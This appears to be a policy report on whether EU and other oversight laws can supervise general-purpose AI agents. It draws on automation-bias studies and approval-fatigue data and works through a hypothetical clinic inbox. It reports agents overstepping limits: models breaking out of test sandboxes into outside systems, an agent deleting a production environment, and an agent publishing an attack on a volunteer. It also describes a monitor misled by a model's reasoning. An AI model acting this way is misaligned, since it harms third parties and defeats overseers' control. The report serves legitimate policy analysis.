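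There is a good case for working at the level of the model. If millions of people use agents every day, supervising each task would be impossible, while one improvement to the model can protect all of them. The provider is also much better placed than a customer to discover a dangerous tendency. But the provider cannot know that this customer wanted to keep the letters from 2016, so some mistakes will be visible only to someone close to the task.

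One authority may enforce both sets of rules. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group provides the model and the system, with some exceptions for specially regulated sectors. When a model developer sells its own agent, the AI Office can therefore examine the model's systemic risks and decide whether the agent's advertising makes the agent high-risk.

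### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models already apply.

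Many systems will have longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. The exception covers further units of the same type and model, so a company that starts selling a hiring agent on 1 December 2027 could keep selling the unchanged product for years without the new duties applying to it or its customers. A competitor that launches on 3 December would have to comply immediately. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on 2 August 2030.

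The exception may help agents less than other software, because agent providers often replace the underlying model. A new model that lets a hiring agent contact and reject applicants by itself looks like a significant change in design. An update that only makes the agent's rankings slightly more accurate is a less clear case.

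## Whether the human whom the law counts on can intervene

The EU AI Act's oversight duty relies on someone who can notice a mistake and act in time, as do the rules on supervised cars, clinical software and the approval of targets. Evidence from a fatal crash, hospital imaging and software development suggests that people often can't, even when they are trained and clearly told to watch.

### The Tempe crash

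On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

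| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The car determines that a collision is imminent but holds back hard braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

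The software classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the driver take over. If braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference.

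The car's design therefore depended on Vasquez. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had about one second. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and not guarding against automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

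Uber trained its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and their foot above the brake. About five months before the crash, it cut each car's crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

The NTSB also reviewed research on people who monitor automation, and concluded that humans are "very poor at this task". Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial work. The agency had already identified inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida and California. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a law that relies on a supervising driver may work less well as the software improves.

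### Radiologists who receive a wrong suggestion

More time alone does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

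*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The last two columns below show how often readers rated a scan as clear when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on it.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated clear, without AI | Same scans rated clear, with AI's false alarm |
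|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography results probably overstate the harm done by wrong advice. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping readers. The aneurysm study avoids this by comparing the same scans with and without AI. But each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings, too few to show that very experienced readers are immune to wrong advice.

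The simulated mammography product was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that inaccurate. A more accurate product would make fewer errors, but its users would have less reason to become suspicious and, if the research on complacency applies here, would catch a smaller share of those errors.

These readers had the images in front of them and the training to interpret them, so they were well placed to review the advice independently, but many still followed it. Warnings may not help much either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The AI Act's requirement that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias may therefore achieve little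 without other measures.

### Forty-one policies and their shared assumption

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and related documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

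Policies that require "meaningful" human oversight generally call for a reviewer who can override the algorithm, understands it and considers other information. Green finds problems with all three. In several American jurisdictions, judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more, even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

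The finding about judges makes it harder to treat disagreement as evidence of real oversight. A recruiter who never departs from the software's ranking deserves suspicion, but one who rejects a fifth of its recommendations at random would look independent and make the results worse. An investigator would need to know whether the reviewer disagreed in the right cases.

A reviewer can catch some of an algorithm's errors without being better at forecasting, and may, for example, know that a file contains another person's criminal record. This weakens another of Green's objections, that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct them. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

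He proposes requiring an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it uses an algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the employee who reviews the output.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Green was writing about tools that produce a score or a recommendation. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and its user may have to approve many of them. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

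*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company recruited for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

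Anthropic tested the same commands on "auto mode", a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to only 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, which it did for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

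Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from new users, according to Anthropic's measurements, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

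That is plausible, and it would mean users had moved from approving actions to vetoing them. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that part of the increase may only reflect people changing a default setting they disliked. The interruption rate also does not show whether users interrupted at the right moments, since stopping an agent to change the colour of a button counts the same as stopping it from deleting a customer's records.

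*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an independent experiment, tested whether people found a coding agent's errors. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks with the agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

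Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A law that requires a "trained" supervisor should therefore specify what the training must cover, because someone can know how to operate an agent without being able to tell when its work is wrong.

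### When people do catch mistakes

Defenders of human oversight can accept all of this and blame how companies have set up that oversight. Hardly anyone could give careful attention to a hundred nearly identical requests. Reviewers might do much better if alerts were rare, if they knew the subject, and if the interface showed them what mattered.

The same studies support this reply. Claude Code's users approve almost every individual command, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan comes up less often and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. (A rejected plan may be unwelcome rather than dangerous, so this shows engagement more than skill at catching hazards.)

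Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily noticed defects that made a check fail, though they also had to pass the checks before moving on. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before seeing how their first three solutions had performed and 51% afterward. Practice may account for some of the improvement. The effect of a single visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between.

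Other measures look promising. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and employers to rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. They argue that long use of AI otherwise wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

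Some products already require different levels of user attention for different actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The user confirms actions with real-world consequences and must actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. The agent declines some high-risk tasks.

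Relying on rare alerts is difficult because something has to decide when to raise one. A hidden defect produces no alert, and neither does a dangerous command that a classifier labels safe. In Tempe, the car did not identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late for most drivers. Well-designed alerts can make good use of a person's attention, but the person then depends on the machine to detect its own errors.

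It is also uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. People may check more carefully when the stakes are real, and some of the 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they did. The interviewees also described checking less when they were busy, sometimes without realising it. The evidence shows that a person's presence does not guarantee a check, but it is too limited to predict how many errors a particular supervisor will catch.

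### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor who cannot prevent an accident may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training among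 the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. It is much easier to blame a supervisor who had a screen, a stop button and a few seconds to act.

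Vasquez had all three, or nearly so. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (*Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, NHPR, 2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a second phone while the show played on the first. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

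She fits Elish's idea only partly, because she did have some control. She chose to stream a television show, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to respond if she had been watching the road. But Uber decided how late the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and whether anyone would check the camera footage. The criminal case dealt only with her, though she had made none of those decisions.

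Legal definitions affect who ends up in this position. Britain's immunity protects the user-in-charge of an authorised car but not the driver of a supervised one. Approval requests can also put the user of an AI agent in this position. If the user approves the agent's sixtieth request of the day and the agent then deletes a company's files, the log will record that a human authorised the deletion. The company that designed the requests can cite that record in its defence, even if its own tests had shown that hardly anyone still reads the requests by that point.

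## Where general-purpose agents fall outside the definitions

The user of an AI agent may take the blame for an action they approved without reading. Whether the law required anyone to supervise the agent depends on definitions that lawmakers mostly wrote for single-purpose machines.

| Test | What it measures | Unit | When it applies | Who bears the duty | Effect of a finding of autonomy on human supervision |
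|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (Britain) | Whether equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately | Journey | At authorisation, and at any disputed moment of a journey | Self-driving entity or licensed operator | In an authorised vehicle, removes the duty to watch the road |
| Clinical software (US) | Whether a professional can review the basis of the advice | Recommendation | Before sale | Manufacturer | None, because the test does not measure autonomy; software that fails may need FDA review |
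| Trading (EU) | Whether software sets any parameter of an order | Order | During trading | Investment firm | Adds monitoring and a kill function |
| Market access (US) | Whether a broker has or provides access to an exchange | Order | Before each order | Broker | None, because the same controls cover orders from people |
| Weapons (US) | Whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention | Engagement | Before development and before fielding | Defence officials and commanders | Adds senior review, but not approval of each attack |
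| Decisions about people (GDPR) | Whether automated processing alone produced the decision | Decision | At each decision | Organisation that makes the decision | Usually adds a right to human intervention, if the decision is allowed at all |
| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | The purpose for which the provider offers the system | Product | Before sale | Provider and deployer | Strengthens supervision that the purpose has already triggered |

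An order is a sensible unit for testing a trading program, because the program produces only orders. A general-purpose agent works on tasks, and one task can include a recommendation, an order, a decision about a person and dozens of steps that fall outside all of these tests. No test in the table uses the whole task as its unit.

### A clinic manager's inbox

Suppose the manager of a small clinic in Antwerp has an AI agent with access to her email, a browser, the clinic's brokerage account and a tool for writing and running code. The provider sells the agent for correspondence, appointments and bookkeeping, and excludes medical advice and recruitment in all its materials. The manager tells the agent to deal with everything in her inbox that doesn't need her.

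A nurse emails a general-purpose agent to ask how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 18 kg. The agent finds a guideline, multiplies 15 mg by 18 and replies that the dose is 270 mg. EU medical device law covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and this provider has excluded medical advice, so neither that law nor the AI Act's provisions for medical devices apply. American law would probably give the same result. Even if the provider offered the agent for dosing, it might be exempt there, because a nurse can check the guideline and the multiplication in seconds. The only person with a duty to check the dose is the nurse, whose professional obligations are the same whether the answer comes from an agent or a colleague.

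In another email, the bank points out that the clinic has €60,000 sitting idle. The agent puts €40,000 of it into an exchange-traded bond fund. On Thursday the manager remembers that salaries of €35,000 are due on Friday, but if the clinic sells the fund that day, the money will not arrive until Monday. Nobody had a specific duty to supervise this purchase. It meets the EU definition of algorithmic trading, because the agent chose the fund, the amount and the timing, but the duties fall on investment firms, and the clinic is not one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the EU's main financial markets directive among the laws that cover finance agents if they give investment advice, but this agent bought the fund without giving any. Managing a company's own cash is not on the AI Act's high-risk list either. An American broker would have had to check the order, but would have found nothing wrong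 with its size or price.

The inbox also contains 40 applications for a receptionist's job. The agent ranks them, invites five people to interviews and rejects the other 35. The GDPR clearly applies, and the clinic is responsible. No person took part in the rejections, so they were unlawful unless an exception applied. How the AI Act applies is less clear, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but this provider excluded recruitment and the manager never asked for a ranking.

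The agent hires a second agent from another company to check the applicants' certificates, and sends it the applications. The clinic is still responsible for the personal data under the GDPR. None of the laws in the table clearly requires anyone to supervise the second agent, which only extracts dates and names from documents.

The vehicle and weapons tests apply here only by analogy. The agent is "travelling autonomously" under the British test for vehicles, because nobody is watching it with a view to immediate intervention. In an authorised car, that would shift responsibility for the driving to a named company. But nobody authorises office agents, so responsibility would stay with the manager, as it would with a driver who fell asleep in an unauthorised car. The agent can also select and engage targets under the American weapons test, since it chose which applicants to reject and then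 emailed them. The manager needed only a subscription to use it, while a weapon with that ability would normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The clinic's fund purchase falls into a gap in scope, because everyone could obey every law and still leave it unsupervised. The ranking falls partly into a gap in enforcement. Lawmakers have put recruitment on the high-risk list, but the duties do not begin until December 2027, and a small clinic may not know that they could apply to it. Guidance, standards and more inspectors can close a gap in enforcement, but closing a gap in scope usually requires a change in the law.

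### A purpose that nobody declared

In a guide for agent builders, AAIF advises teams to review an agent's legal classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users.

This is good advice for a company with a compliance department, but the clinic manager changed none of these things deliberately. The applications arrived in a mailbox that the agent could already read. The AI Act can pass a provider's obligations to a customer who changes a system's purpose. Here, though, the provider excluded the high-risk use and the customer did not request it. The agent chose it to carry out a broad instruction.

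An employer who tells an assistant to deal with the inbox is arguably responsible for whatever the assistant does with it. This argument is fair under the GDPR, because the clinic can stop using the agent or read the applications itself. It is less convincing for the AI Act's design duties, which a customer cannot meet.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the operator of a general-purpose platform can protect itself by restricting the platform's purpose "contractually and technically" or by designing the platform for the strictest rules that its foreseeable uses would trigger. The technical restriction is especially important because it prevents the excluded use. For example, an agent can be built to recognise job applications and refuse to rank them. If only the contract excludes ranking, a customer can still use the agent for it and may be left with the provider's duties.

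Some harmful acts fall under no regulated purpose. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Presumably nobody sells an agent for this purpose, and the AI Act's high-risk list does not mention it. The volunteer might have a claim for defamation afterwards, but the Act's human oversight duty would not have required anyone to read the article before it was published.

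### Approvals without a reviewer

Suppose instead that the agent asks the manager to approve each step. The agent takes 200 steps, and she spends five seconds on each request, or about 17 minutes in total. The log records 200 human decisions.

Whether human approval changes an agent's legal position depends on which legal test applies. A weapon would fall outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon if the approvals included the choice of each target. Approval would not change whether a trade counts as algorithmic trading under the EU definition, because the agent still chose the fund and the amount. Under the GDPR, a token approval should not count, although a regulator would have to show that the approval was token.

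Such approvals make the least difference under the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a hiring system may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, if the system's output heavily influences who advances. Nominal review is therefore mainly an enforcement problem under the EU's rules on trading and high-risk AI, but it can still put a system outside the rules wherever a definition counts any human action as intervention.

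Agents also make it harder to detect when human review is only nominal. A recruiter who approves a ranking at least sees it, while the clinic manager might see only a request to "send 35 messages", which accurately describes the step but not its effect on 35 people.

### Harmless steps that add up

One applicant, a former bookkeeper, is also a patient at the clinic. The agent searches the mailbox for information about each candidate and finds that she cancelled three appointments in the spring because she was too ill to travel. It ranks her 31st, with the note "may have limited availability".

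Searching a mailbox and summarising the results are ordinary office tasks. The harm comes from combining the patient's correspondence and the applicant's file. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of health data, so this was very probably unlawful. But a supervisor approving one step at a time would have had no obvious reason to refuse any step before the ranking, and the ranking alone would not have shown where the note came from.

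Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a similar weakness in the AI Act's approach to privacy. The Act's data rules are written for a finite dataset that a developer can clean before the system goes live, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works and moves it between contexts that people would keep apart. Clinic staff, for example, know not to mix patients' emails with job applications, even when both are in the same mailbox.

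Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, linked systems are assessed together if their combined purpose is high-risk. This helps when a provider has divided a hiring service into four modules, but less when a single agent has a harmless purpose and combines tasks in a high-risk way only because of what is in the mailbox.

Trading law deals with a simpler version of this problem by limiting totals as well as individual orders. A clinic could similarly limit how much money its agent moves in a day, but it is much harder to set a numerical limit on inferences about a patient.

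### Limits that move during use

A driverless car may be authorised only for certain roads, and the eye-screening system IDx-DR works with a particular type of camera and patient. An agent with a browser can act on any site where its user's passwords work. Its nearest equivalent to operating limits is a list of permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of an email agent that may need permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

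A list of what an agent can do is less reliable if the agent can run code. An agent with no tool for deleting files may be able to write a short program that deletes them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Writing software is not in itself one of the AI Act's high-risk uses.

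Stopping an agent is also less useful than stopping a car. A car can pull over, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent placing orders or executing transactions may have no clear "safe state" to return to. If the manager had stopped her agent at noon, it might already have sent 20 of the 35 rejections. The remaining applicants would have heard nothing, and the money would already have been in the fund.

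The user can also change the degree of autonomy. Suppose the manager tires of approving requests after an hour and selects a setting that lets the agent continue without asking. A test applied to each event, such as the GDPR's, can reflect the change immediately, while a test applied to the product before sale may reflect only the original setting. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system can require a new assessment if it is changed after sale in a way the provider did not foresee or plan. A provider that includes a setting for turning off approvals has presumably planned for people to use it, so using it would probably not count as such a change.

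The sensible solution is to assess an agent at the most autonomous setting its provider offers. The AI Act allows for this, because it requires a high-risk system's oversight measures to match its level of autonomy. Most agents are not high-risk, however, so the question of which setting counts will never arise for them.

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone changing its settings, for example as it builds up a memory of earlier tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. An agent that drifts into a high-risk use is a harder case, because its provider may never have assessed it as high-risk.

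### Agents that approve one another's work

When the clinic's agent sends the applications to the second agent, the second agent may ask its user for permission to contact the applicants' former employers. Its user is the clinic's agent, which gives permission. The second company's log records that the user approved the request, although no person saw the request.

Most definitions in the table assume that whoever instructs the machine is a person or an organisation with people in it. A provider could design its agent to request approval before every important step, yet no human would review those steps if another company's software gave the approvals. An inspector would need both companies' logs to find this out.

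Responsibility is also hard to trace. The second provider knows that it received 40 documents, but perhaps not that someone is using the results to choose a receptionist. The clinic knows about the job but may not know that the second agent exists. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that emerge from interactions between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for doing so. The Code does recognise that such risks can emerge even when no single output is harmful.

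EU trading law has a simpler rule that keeps a firm fully responsible for any algorithm it buys from a vendor. Applying this rule to the clinic would at least make one party clearly responsible, however long the chain became. The rule works well for an investment firm, which can test the algorithm and employ people who understand it. But a clinic with one manager would be responsible for agents it had never heard of, so the provider whose agent chose them would have to take on part of the duty.

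### Models that are still being tested

Product rules usually apply once a company sells a product or puts it to use. In 2026, several AI models affected outside organisations while their developers were still testing them.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its models entering outside organisations' systems, and in September it added a fourth. According to Anthropic's September assessment, all four occurred in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by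 the models to conceal their actions.

Humans did little to supervise the models during the runs, each of which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic did not identify it until August. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the records. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A newer type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

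The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. Security exercises before release are a standard form of testing, which supports their reading.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach the real world. But the Act describes real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That sounds like a trial a company plans, whereas these models reached the real world because of a faulty connection. The description fits another incident slightly better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government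 body, in which a model took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

A second answer is that a model may already have been in service when the test took place. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers many models that companies use only internally. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service if it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". If the company has built its own model into that system, the preamble treats the model as placed on the market. Models made solely for scientific research are exempt, but Pistillo would not apply this exemption to a model that also helps develop products.

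On this reading, the result may depend on when and where the company's staff began using the model. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal, general-purpose research model. If employees in the EU were already using it for ordinary work, the exemption for testing before service might have ended. If only employees in the United States were using it, the argument that the exemption had ended would be weaker. Pistillo considers the Act's application to internal use an open question.

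OpenAI's case may similarly depend on whether either of its two models was on sale in the EU at the time. If one was, the exemption should not cover it. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which implies that the first was already on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the models as unreleased.

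The strongest argument for applying the Act may be that a provider's duty to assess systemic risk covers the model's whole lifecycle. Pistillo notes that, for models within the Act, this includes development before release. A regulator could then treat an incident as evidence that the company assessed the risks of its testing poorly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could count as such a failure. It is still uncertain whether the duty can apply to a model that has never been released and may never be.

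The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might amount to placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

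Formal proceedings had not begun by 6 December 2026. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies first supplied documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, but a spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

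Traffic and trading law avoid much of this argument because their duties depend on where a machine acts, whatever its stage of development. The Uber car in Tempe was a test vehicle, but it was on a public road, so its driver had a driver's duties. EU trading firms must test algorithms away from live markets, and an order that reaches the exchange by mistake still counts as an order.

Even if the Commission wins the dispute over the exemption, the AI Act may not have required a person to watch these tests, because a general-purpose model in a security exercise is not clearly a high-risk system.

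### The case that existing law is enough

The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

*AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the fullest case that the absence of the word "agent" from the Act is deliberate and harmless. The Act defines AI systems by what they do, so that lawmakers don't have to amend it whenever engineers find a new way to build them. Agents meet every part of the definition because they operate with varying levels of autonomy, infer how to respond and affect their surroundings.

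The same work maps nine kinds of agent to the EU laws that their actions trigger. Most of the nine use similar technology, but their legal positions differ greatly. An agent that screens CVs needs the full set of high-risk safeguards, while one that summarises meetings mainly has to meet transparency rules. An agent's legal position depends on its field, the outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents also handle personal data, so the GDPR applies to them whatever their classification under the AI Act. A provider's first task is to list everything the agent can do, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

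The argument against a special law for agents is strong. Such a law would have to define an agent, and companies would then argue over whether their products met the definition. It might also impose the same duties on the meeting summariser as on the recruiter. The clinic example partly supports the argument, because the GDPR covered the rejected applicants without anyone having to decide what an agent is.

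But a law can cover an agent without requiring anyone to supervise it. The clinic's agent meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system throughout the day. When it buys the fund, the Act prohibits harmful manipulation and may require disclosure that it is an AI, but neither rule makes anyone responsible for stopping the purchase. Although the Commission is right about the definitions, the Act's oversight requirements still do not cover the purchase.

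MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that Virkkunen's comments prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The Commission says that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and constitute an AI system, but that it is difficult to be more precise because the law does not define "agent".

The gap in scope can be defended as intentional, and the defense is persuasive when the person who takes the risk is the one who suffers from it. The law does not make a company appoint a supervisor when it invests its own cash badly without software. Similarly, if the manager chooses to give an agent the clinic's brokerage password, she and the clinic bear the loss. The defense is less persuasive when the harm falls on employees whose salaries arrive late, or on the volunteer who became the subject of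 an agent's article.

### Late standards and few inspectors

Critics of the Commission's view often accept that the Act applies. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that it applies in principle but "falls short in practice", because companies do not know how to comply. They want European technical standards to explain how a person can oversee an autonomous agent, and they want the AI Office to issue guidance on the risks that model providers must foresee when others build agents on their models.

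*AI Agents Under EU Law* agrees with much of this, though it considers the Act's definition adequate. It found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The bodies writing the standards had set a target of late 2026, but the draft on risk management alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The paper also quotes a warning from The Future Society, a think tank, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati work there, so the warning is not independent of their assessment.

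Work on agents was still at an early stage in November. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice. The Commission has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

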